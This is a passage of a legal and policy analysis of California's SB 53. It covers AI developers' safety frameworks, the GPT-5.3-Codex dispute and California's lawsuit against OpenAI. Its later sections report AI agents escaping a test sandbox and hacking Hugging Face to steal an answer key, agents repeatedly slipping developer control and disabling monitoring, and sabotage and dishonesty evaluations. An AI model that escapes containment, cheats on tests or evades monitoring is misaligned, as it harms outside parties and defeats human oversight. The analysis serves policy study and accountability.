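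Meta commits to a standard of effort when it writes, "We conduct risk assessments and assign risk thresholds with maximum elicitation in mind". Suppose a model has a 3% chance of producing a usable answer each time Meta's testers ask it a question about making a pathogen. If they ask each question 10 times, the model would give at least one usable answer to about 26% of the questions. If they ask 100 times, it would do so for about 95%. The attorney general's expert could testify that 100 attempts are inexpensive and routine, so testers with maximum elicitation in mind would not stop at 10.

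Meta could answer that "in mind" describes an aim, and that reading "maximum" literally would make every test a violation, because a tester could always have tried harder. It could also point out that the same passage refers to the tools available in the proposed deployment. A test without search tools might therefore be appropriate for a product that has none.

A court would probably read the sentence as a promise of serious effort. Experts would then disagree about what that requires, much as the Eleventh Circuit expected them to disagree about reasonable security in LabMD. The state would probably win if Meta had stopped at 10 attempts and lose if it had stopped at 60. Meta would have a weak argument that it lacked fair notice, because it chose the word "maximum". Meta also promised to publish details about elicitation, which would give the state much of its evidence.

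Small differences in wording could affect this kind of case. Google promises only to "seek to apply appropriate" tools, which is weaker than Meta's sentence. xAI promises "state-of-the-art" evaluations, and an expert could compare its tests with what other leading developers were doing at the time.

OpenAI describes its use of outside experts in hedged terms: "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts in relevant domains". If OpenAI released a model that no outsider had tested, the attorney general could easily prove it and still lose, because "may" lets OpenAI choose whether to seek outside input.

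The state would have to find another duty that OpenAI had broken. OpenAI's transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so a false statement there could be a violation. A hedged sentence might also be misleading in itself. In the Coca-Cola case, the D.C. Court of Appeals held that a company that announces a goal implies that it intends to take steps toward it. A developer that had decided never to consult outsiders would arguably give a similar false impression by writing that it "may" do so, but the state would need internal evidence of that decision.

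A hedge can also weaken a specific promise elsewhere in the same document. xAI calls evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use". But it promises a full assessment only once a year, and writes that it "may also conduct smaller-scale model evaluations" when it releases an updated model. If xAI released a new model eight months after its last full assessment, the attorney general would rely on the word "precondition", and xAI could reply that a few small tests met that condition. The state could probably punish a release with no tests, but might not be able to punish one with only a few small ones.

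### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this document would serve as its framework under the law, while the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had published since 2023, would "remain our voluntary safety policy". Anthropic described the compliance framework as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI models, and loss of control. It includes a tiered system for evaluating models' abilities in these areas.

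Anthropic's best-known commitments are in its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, the company writes that it will use separate documents to handle legal requirements that exceed or differ from the policy.

OpenAI made a similar division in May. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and described the new document as focused on specific regulatory obligations. It designed the new framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", while its voluntary document covers practices that go further. (Critics have disputed what OpenAI's wording on safeguards against misalignment requires.)

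A company that divides its promises this way can break the voluntary ones without breaching SB 53's duty to comply. The attorney general could object that the law defines a framework as documented protocols for handling catastrophic risk, whatever the company calls them. Anthropic's voluntary policy arguably fits that definition, and Anthropic lists the two documents under one heading on its *Voluntary Commitments* page.

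The company probably has the better argument. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with a framework that covers ten listed subjects, and Anthropic writes that the voluntary policy is "not designed to be comprehensive". OpenAI has separated its documents less cleanly. It writes in its legal framework that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices", and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how it governs deployment. The attorney general could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding.

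SB 53's ban on false statements covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in general, not only what it says about its legal framework. For example, if Anthropic announced that it had kept its voluntary promise to maintain safeguards against biological weapons when it had switched them off, the statement would violate the law unless the good-faith exception applied.

SB 53 might not cover some false statements about the voluntary policy, because Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" differently there. The policy uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A biological attack on that scale would easily meet the legal definition. But the policy also has a threshold for models that can automate AI research, partly because rapid progress could upset the global balance of power. A false statement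 about that threshold might not concern catastrophic risk as California defines it.

A broken voluntary promise is also harder to punish than a false report about it. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it published one after eight months, it would have missed the deadline without necessarily lying. But the promise itself would be misleading if Anthropic had privately abandoned the schedule and left it on its website.

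Consumer law could still apply to the voluntary policy. The state did not make Anthropic publish it, so Anthropic would have a weaker argument that the policy was compelled speech. But the FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, an obstacle that SB 53 removes for the legal framework.

### Whether binding frameworks become vaguer

A company that the state can fine for missing its own target has a reason to remove the target. Anthropic's experience shows how easily a developer can miss one. In a passage that ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic disclosed several ways in which it had fallen short of an earlier version of its policy:

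- It had finished one round of evaluations three days late.
- Some of its evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, in which testers run the model many times and keep the best answer.
- It had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned.

The policy was voluntary, so these lapses had little consequence for Anthropic beyond some embarrassment. If an SB 53 framework had contained the same requirements, each lapse could have been a violation, and good faith would not have excused even the three-day delay.

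xAI offers the clearest example of a framework becoming vaguer. xAI (2025) published numerical limits in August 2025, and xAI (2025) kept them in the version of December 30, which it wrote to comply with SB 53. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The model also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI named four tests of dangerous abilities as well, including one on practical virology.

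In June 2026, xAI removed the numbers, the names of the tests and a section on third-party review from its framework. It now writes that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" for weapons risks. It also says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but does not set out any tiers. xAI seems to have taken that sentence from OpenAI's framework, which was published a month earlier and does describe its tiers.

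The old limits were not demanding, though. A model that lied in 49% of cases on MASK would have passed. The limit on restricted questions depended on an internal test, and xAI did not say whether the questions included attempts to trick the model into answering. A model that answered 1 in 100 plain questions might answer many more when a user tried to trick it. But the state could have asked xAI for the figure and compared it with the limit, and it may still do so for any model released while the December version was in force.

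The timing suggests that SB 53 was not the only cause. xAI kept its numbers when the law took effect and dropped them six months later, in a revision whose footnotes cite the European Union's code of practice for AI. The revision also covers some subjects more fully, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

xAI may even have increased its legal risk. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and how it uses third parties to assess risk. The attorney general could argue that a document with no thresholds, and no stated role for outside testers, is not a compliant framework. That case would probably be easier to prove than one about whether xAI's evaluations were state-of-the-art. The duty to publish therefore sets some limit on how vague a developer can be, even though SB 53 never says how strict its thresholds must be.

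Meta and Google moved in the other direction on some points. An earlier version of Meta's framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The current version requires safeguards if a model could "substantially contribute" to one. A model about as useful to an attacker as an experienced chemist would not uniquely enable an attack, since the attacker could recruit a chemist, but it could contribute substantially. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous", which seems fair on this point.

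Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) was the last version before SB 53 took effect. The April 2026 version tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. These improvements mostly concern when safeguards apply and how strong they are, and they don't commit Google's testers to a particular amount of effort.

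The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, reached a similar conclusion about the whole group in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). It found that the companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

Vague commitments also predate SB 53. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized the document because its sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

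Anthropic's most criticized change was to its voluntary policy, which is probably not binding under SB 53. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It also moved some stronger security measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and removed radiological and nuclear risks along with references to cyber operations. The binding compliance framework is broader, at least in subject matter. It covers all of those risks, presumably because California's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

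Later revisions of the voluntary policy made some thresholds more precise. In February, Anthropic defined its threshold for automated research as a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July, Anthropic had replaced this with two alternatives:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
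- AI progress was running at double its earlier rate, and it was plausible that automation was largely responsible.

A regulator could check the second definition more easily than the first version, though experts would still disagree about how to measure progress.

These examples don't isolate the effect of SB 53. A better test would compare the five companies with developers that the law does not cover, which could include some of the others among the twelve companies with published policies that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed in December 2025. Researchers could also reapply the 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which draws on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The evidence so far is one clear case of a binding framework becoming harder to enforce and two cases of companies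 tightening parts of theirs.

### The case for flexible commitments

Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance, initially disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the pause commitment but came to view the update more favorably. They concluded that it was "better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments" a company would not follow. Anthropic had argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund also noted that the old policy already let Anthropic weaken its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Keeping the promise and then using this escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its model added little risk.

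Strict commitments can also distort tests. Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. A company in that position would benefit from tests that failed to draw out a model's full capabilities, and if its framework promised only appropriate testing, it could run such tests and still claim to have complied. A legal duty to withhold any model that reaches a certain score would create the same incentive unless the framework also specified how the company must test.

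The argument for flexibility is stronger for safeguards than for testing. A company that pauses development gives up revenue and perhaps its lead, and it cannot make its competitors pause too. Giving a model 100 attempts at each question instead of 10 costs much less, and a company can do it whatever its competitors do. The company might reasonably refuse to name the best test for next year's model, but it can still promise a minimum level of effort today.

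Flexibility also loses the company some trust. Williams and Freund acknowledged that many people had thought the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework" under the new policy.

A company can reduce this problem by explaining its changes publicly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a log of changes to its non-binding safety goals. In July 2026, for example, it revised its goal for updating its public constitution, the document that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. The 90-day deadline used to run from relevant internal updates and now runs from the deployment of models trained on the updated constitution, which could be considerably later. Because the change is logged, readers can see it and object to it. SB 53 requires a similar public justification for material changes to a legal framework.

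California may still demand more detail. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, includes the level of detail frameworks should have among the choices the state faces as it implements the law. Any such demand would have to rest on the statute's requirement that a framework describe the developer's approach.

### Whether following a framework shows that testing was adequate

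A developer can follow its own policy and still have weak evidence that its model is safe. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

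METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. A hospital might take every patient's temperature as its rules require, and have records showing full compliance, but still miss fevers if its thermometers never read above 37°C.

Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require more certainty than this. Anthropic promises that its reports will describe the abilities and tendencies of models that might be able to sabotage important work, its monitoring, and the overall risk. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not carry out sabotage with disastrous consequences, but accepts that an early argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". METR judged the risk low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. Anthropic could therefore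 publish a report that met its policy even if much of the evidence did not convince METR.

Anthropic had shown METR examples withheld from the public version of the report, so METR could judge the report better than an ordinary reader. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only the published report would probably have viewed the monitoring more favorably. The state might not discover such a gap unless it opened an investigation.

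METR's review would probably not help the state prove that Anthropic had made a false statement about risk. METR agreed with the company's conclusion, which Anthropic could cite as evidence that its claim was reasonable. The attorney general would have to argue that Anthropic had expressed more confidence than its evidence justified, which might be misleading, but the good-faith exception could still protect the statement.

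The FTC's substantiation doctrine seems better suited to METR's criticism, because the FTC could ask experts such as METR whether Anthropic had adequate evidence for its claim. The FTC would first have to show that the claim was an objective claim about a product and mattered to customers, and Anthropic could answer that it was publishing a risk assessment, not advertising Claude. SB 53 doesn't require proof that a claim mattered to customers, but it has no general rule that a developer must have adequate evidence before calling a risk low.

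## GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over what OpenAI's framework required

The first public accusation that a developer had broken SB 53 by ignoring its own framework came about six weeks after the law took effect. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software and carries out long tasks on a computer. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework did not require those safeguards for this model, and did not claim to have them in place. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

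### The passage in dispute

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a table that lists the risk and the safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. A model has "High" cybersecurity capability if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. For such a model, one line in the safeguards column requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" and refers to Appendix C.2. These safeguards protect against the model itself, rather than against a customer who misuses it.

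According to the risk column, a model that could get around OpenAI's own restrictions and monitoring could undermine the company's control over every other risk. That statement begins with the condition "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which is missing from the safeguards column. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to complete something like a cyberattack, without a human directing it.

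OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described the release as "the first launch we are treating as High capability in the Cybersecurity domain". The model had succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as such as a precaution because it could not rule this out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded on X, where he wrote that this was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", as Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the release.

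OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards". Most of the measures it described targeted malicious users. It had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some users to verify their identity. To catch misbehavior by the model itself, OpenAI ran software that reviewed its staff's use of Codex after the fact. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which it justifies its safeguards under the framework.

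### The allegation and the replies

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but had not put in place the misalignment safeguards its framework required for such models. The group said this violated SB 53, which had made such failures a violation of state law since January 1. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the lapse "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

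OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI had made the same point in a note near the end of the system card, where it said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and "could give the impression" that every model with High cybersecurity capability needed the safeguards. It promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions.

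Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, rejected this. Calvin said OpenAI should have either admitted that it had not followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. OpenAI instead called the criteria ambiguous, but Calvin said "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before releasing the model. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also found OpenAI's explanation unconvincing.

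The allegation assumed that the Preparedness Framework was then OpenAI's framework under SB 53. OpenAI did not dispute this in the replies that Fortune reported. Disputing it would have been risky, because a large developer must have a compliant framework on its website. If the Preparedness Framework was only a voluntary policy, OpenAI would have had to point to some other document.

### What OpenAI could show about autonomy

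Under OpenAI's own reading of its framework, it had to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it had no definitive way to find out. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this ability and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing computer commands. Ten months earlier, it had listed long-range autonomy as a subject for research.

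A proxy test can mislead in either direction. A model might finish many short tasks but lose its way during a three-day operation, or do badly on a test because the testers gave it poor tools. The more basic problem was that OpenAI had set no threshold score for autonomy, so no result on TerminalBench could have counted as a failure. For cybersecurity, OpenAI had set scores in advance that would suggest a model was High, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached all of them. The model scored 77.3% on a version of TerminalBench, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to figures that Mowshowitz reproduced.

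The rest of the evidence was mixed, with some supporting OpenAI. The security company Irregular tested the model on CyScenarioBench, which Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes as a set of multi-stage hacking scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI also had no evidence that the model was inclined to sabotage its work or escape.

Other findings in the same system card supported the critics. OpenAI wrote that the model's results in the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model find new results after tens of hours of analysis. On sabotage tasks run by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, the model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo noted that the tasks were short and that it had explicitly told the model to carry out sabotage. But it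 also warned that gains like these may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model's inability to do harm, and OpenAI's defense was an argument of that kind.

Mowshowitz's strongest criticism was that OpenAI was inconsistent: it could not rule out either High cybersecurity capability or long-range autonomy, but it assumed the model had only the cybersecurity capability. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's caution, but it does not quite establish a breach, because OpenAI never defined a High level of autonomy in its framework or promised there to assume the worst about an ability it could not measure.

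### How a court might read the framework

A court that began with the text would probably favor the Midas Project, because the line requiring safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. Similarly, if a clinic's leaflet listed the risk "combined with alcohol, this drug causes drowsiness" next to the rule "do not drive after taking this drug", most patients would think the rule applied to them even if they had not been drinking.

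Appendix C.2, to which the disputed line refers, also supports this reading. It lists several claims that OpenAI could make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Cybersecurity is the only category in which the table requires misalignment safeguards at the High level. If those safeguards applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, this claim would be almost useless, because OpenAI could not make it for any model that needed it. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a document without effect.

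OpenAI also has textual arguments. The safeguards appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only misalignment risk in that row depends on autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it selects safeguards by first identifying plausible ways the risk could materialize in a particular deployment. If a model cannot act alone for long, there may be no plausible way for the risk to materialize.

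The two readings differ mainly in what happens when nobody knows how autonomous a model is. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed safeguards unless it could show that the model lacked autonomy, and it had no robust test for that. On OpenAI's reading, it needed no safeguards until it found autonomy, so a weak test worked in its favor. A reliable test would have made the ambiguity almost harmless, because if it showed that the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI could have made that claim under Appendix C.2 and complied on either reading.

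A court could instead ask what OpenAI meant when it wrote the passage. It would want evidence from April 2025, such as drafts or minutes of the Safety Advisory Group, because a company accused of breaking a rule has a reason to say later that it meant something narrower. OpenAI said it had only "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous, which does not establish how its staff had understood it before then. Its defense would be much weaker if emails from January 2026 showed employees trying to get the safeguards ready.

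Even good evidence of what OpenAI intended might not be enough. Courts that interpret contracts usually ask what the words would mean to a reasonable reader, and they often resolve remaining doubt against the party that wrote them. A framework is not a contract, and OpenAI could answer that courts are reluctant to penalize someone for breaking an unclear rule. But OpenAI wrote this rule and could have corrected it at any time.

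A third approach is to ask what overall impression the document gives readers, as the FTC does in deception cases. OpenAI's concession that its wording "could give the impression" that the safeguards were mandatory would be very useful to a regulator taking this approach. SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements lends itself to a similar approach. The attorney general could argue that readers of the system card's introduction would think OpenAI had activated every safeguard for a High model, because the qualification came many pages later. OpenAI would point out that it disclosed the qualification in the same document, and it could invoke the law's good-faith exception for statements.

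That exception does not cover the duty to comply, so the plain text is the state's strongest argument. The state would probably have the better case on that duty, though not an easy one. A judge who agreed might still impose a small penalty, because OpenAI's reading was at least arguable and the company had published the facts its critics used.

### Whether the system card changed the framework

OpenAI might also argue that its note in the system card resolved the issue as of February 5, the day of the release. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the justification for it, and the note included both OpenAI's interpretation and a reason.

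But OpenAI presented the note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant, not as a change, and said that future versions would be clearer. This implies that the current version remained in force as written. Under OpenAI's own amendment procedure, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, but the note does not mention any such review. If a company could amend its framework with a remark in another document, readers could not rely on the framework alone to know what the company had promised.

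Timing is also a problem because the disputed safeguards concern "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use by OpenAI's own staff, and that use began before the public release. OpenAI's developers had said that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its training and manage its deployment. If this use was large in scale and took place after January 1, OpenAI may already have been in breach when it published the note. A new rule adopted on February 5 would not excuse that breach, though a clarification might, but only if a court accepted that the old rule had always meant the same thing.

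### Who resolves an ambiguity before release

OpenAI resolved this ambiguity itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered when that is unclear. OpenAI did not say who should interpret an unclear safeguard, but its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and can act without them, though the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

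In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework requires and which it only encourages or allows. Their conclusion, stated in the title, would be an awkward defense for OpenAI. If the framework guaranteed nothing, OpenAI could hardly have broken it, but the company might then have failed its separate duty under SB 53 to publish real protocols for managing catastrophic risk.

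Other companies have also interpreted their own rules in their favor, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which draws on the Midas Project's monitoring. In August 2025, a week after publishing its 50% limit for dishonesty on the MASK test, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. Although the limit was a precise number, xAI justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

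Google's case came a week after GPT-5.3-Codex. Google had promised new evaluations for updates that materially increased performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about evaluations, Google first replied that the earlier model's evaluations still applied, then said it had done additional ones.

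Gallagher points out that no independent body resolves such disputes before a model ships. The audits that the legislature dropped from SB 53 might have helped, because an auditor could well have noticed the mismatch between the columns of OpenAI's table. Under the final law, the first outsider who can decide the question is a judge, and only if the attorney general sues.

### What followed

The California Attorney General's Office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety. It would not confirm or deny an investigation, and it has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex.

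Fortune wrote that OpenAI could be fined millions of dollars. Mowshowitz thought this too little to matter and wrote that he would not delay the release by even a day to avoid it. He added that the law would punish OpenAI for making a good initial commitment and for being honest about not meeting it.

The Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's SB 53 framework since May 2026, contains no such commitment. It places autonomy and the ability to deceive in new "loss of control" tiers, most of which OpenAI calls exploratory. It attaches no particular safeguards to any tier and promises only "appropriate safety mitigations". The new framework therefore avoids the ambiguity by leaving out the specific requirement, which stayed in the Preparedness Framework.

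In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, over several days. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Johnston argued that the February defense no longer worked, because such a model "clearly has long-range autonomy" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). That seems right about the models involved in July, but it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. By August, OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework and had introduced monitoring that added about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

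The Midas Project made new allegations in September, this time under the May document. It said OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without assigning any of them a risk tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had instead published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, and these did not assess loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied.

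This allegation also depends on wording. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some room to omit the tiers. But it also wrote, without that qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made no such estimate for Astra, it broke its framework. If it made one but did not publish a summary, it would not have met SB 53's requirement to include that summary in its transparency report. The attorney general could ask for the assessment to find out which happened. The state sued OpenAI in November, but the first page of its complaint does not cite SB 53's penalty section.

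## California v. OpenAI: the lawsuit after the Hugging Face intrusion

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a cyberattack that the company's own AI agents carried out in July. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tests its models. California had a new statute written for companies like OpenAI, but the first page of the complaint cites only two much older laws, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the law of public nuisance. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack, mainly over how it marketed ChatGPT. Neither state has proved its case, so their accounts of OpenAI's conduct are allegations except where OpenAI has confirmed them.

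### The July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. The agents ran inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Hundreds of them got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number at 700.

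According to the California Attorney General's complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), writing on behalf of 15 states, said the agents were trying to steal an answer key so they could cheat on the test. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21.

The agents were running without some of the safeguards that stop OpenAI's public products from hacking. Bonta criticizes OpenAI for this, but testers have a good reason to remove such safeguards. A model that refuses to hack will score low even if it could hack well, so testers who want to measure its best performance have to switch the refusals off. They then depend entirely on containment to keep the model from hacking outside systems.

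Bonta's stronger allegation is that OpenAI contained its agents poorly and had reason to know it. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. He says that in another incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. He also says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

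### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An escape by hundreds of hacking agents sounds like such an incident, but the statute defines the term narrowly. It covers only four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
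- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

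OpenAI lost control of its models in July, but the attack is not known to have injured anyone, which rules out the first three categories. Pho concluded in a report on the law's limits that the definition as a whole was too narrow to cover the attack.

Only the fourth category leaves room for argument. The exception for tests might not have helped OpenAI, because the company had designed its test to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, and escaping through a gap in security is not in itself deception. The state would also have had to connect the break-in to a higher risk of a disaster on the scale SB 53 describes.

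A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents may not have been taking part in a test. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported this to the state, because the law exempts incident reports from public records requests.

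The definition has some strange results. If the agents had caused $900 million in damage without hurting anyone, the second and third categories would not have applied. The first category would not cover the theft of the weights of OpenAI's best model if the thief harmed nobody with them. The public learned about the July attack because the victim noticed it. If none of the 80 or so other losses of control injured anyone, OpenAI probably had no duty to report most of them, and the attorney general had to find out by investigating.

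### From the multistate letter to the lawsuit

The first official response came on August 3, when Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, and 14 other Republican attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida, Alabama and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign.

The attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection, privacy and other laws. They relied on news reports of warning signs from before July. An agent had apparently left notes for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's restrictions, and monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. The attorneys general asked OpenAI not to punish whistleblowers and to preserve 11 categories of documents, including anything about its policies for running evaluations safely.

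They also asked OpenAI to stop every internal evaluation that prompts its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way. This request is in some tension with SB 53. Developers use hacking tests to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and OpenAI promises in its framework to assess models before deployment. A long pause would have forced it to hold back new models or release them with weaker evidence about what they could do. But the letter was only a request, and better containment would have satisfied both the 15 states and the framework.

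Alabama went further on August 21, opening an investigation under its own Deceptive Trade Practices Act and sending OpenAI a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He was also among the officials who had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring the year before, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico story. In return, OpenAI had signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety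 and security. Since OpenAI made these commitments directly to the state, Bonta could presumably enforce them without showing that any consumer had read them. The first page of his complaint does not mention the agreement.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The dispute matters because SB 53 gives the attorney general no special right to see a developer's test records, so subpoenas were his main way to get them. If his account is right, they did not work very well.

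He then sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit claims that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

### The statements California calls deceptive

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public with four assurances:

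- It had put appropriate safeguards in place throughout the development of its products.
- Those safeguards included robust monitoring of its models.
- It tested models in secure sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing real damage.
- It ran its experimental testing sessions under strict control and with constant oversight.

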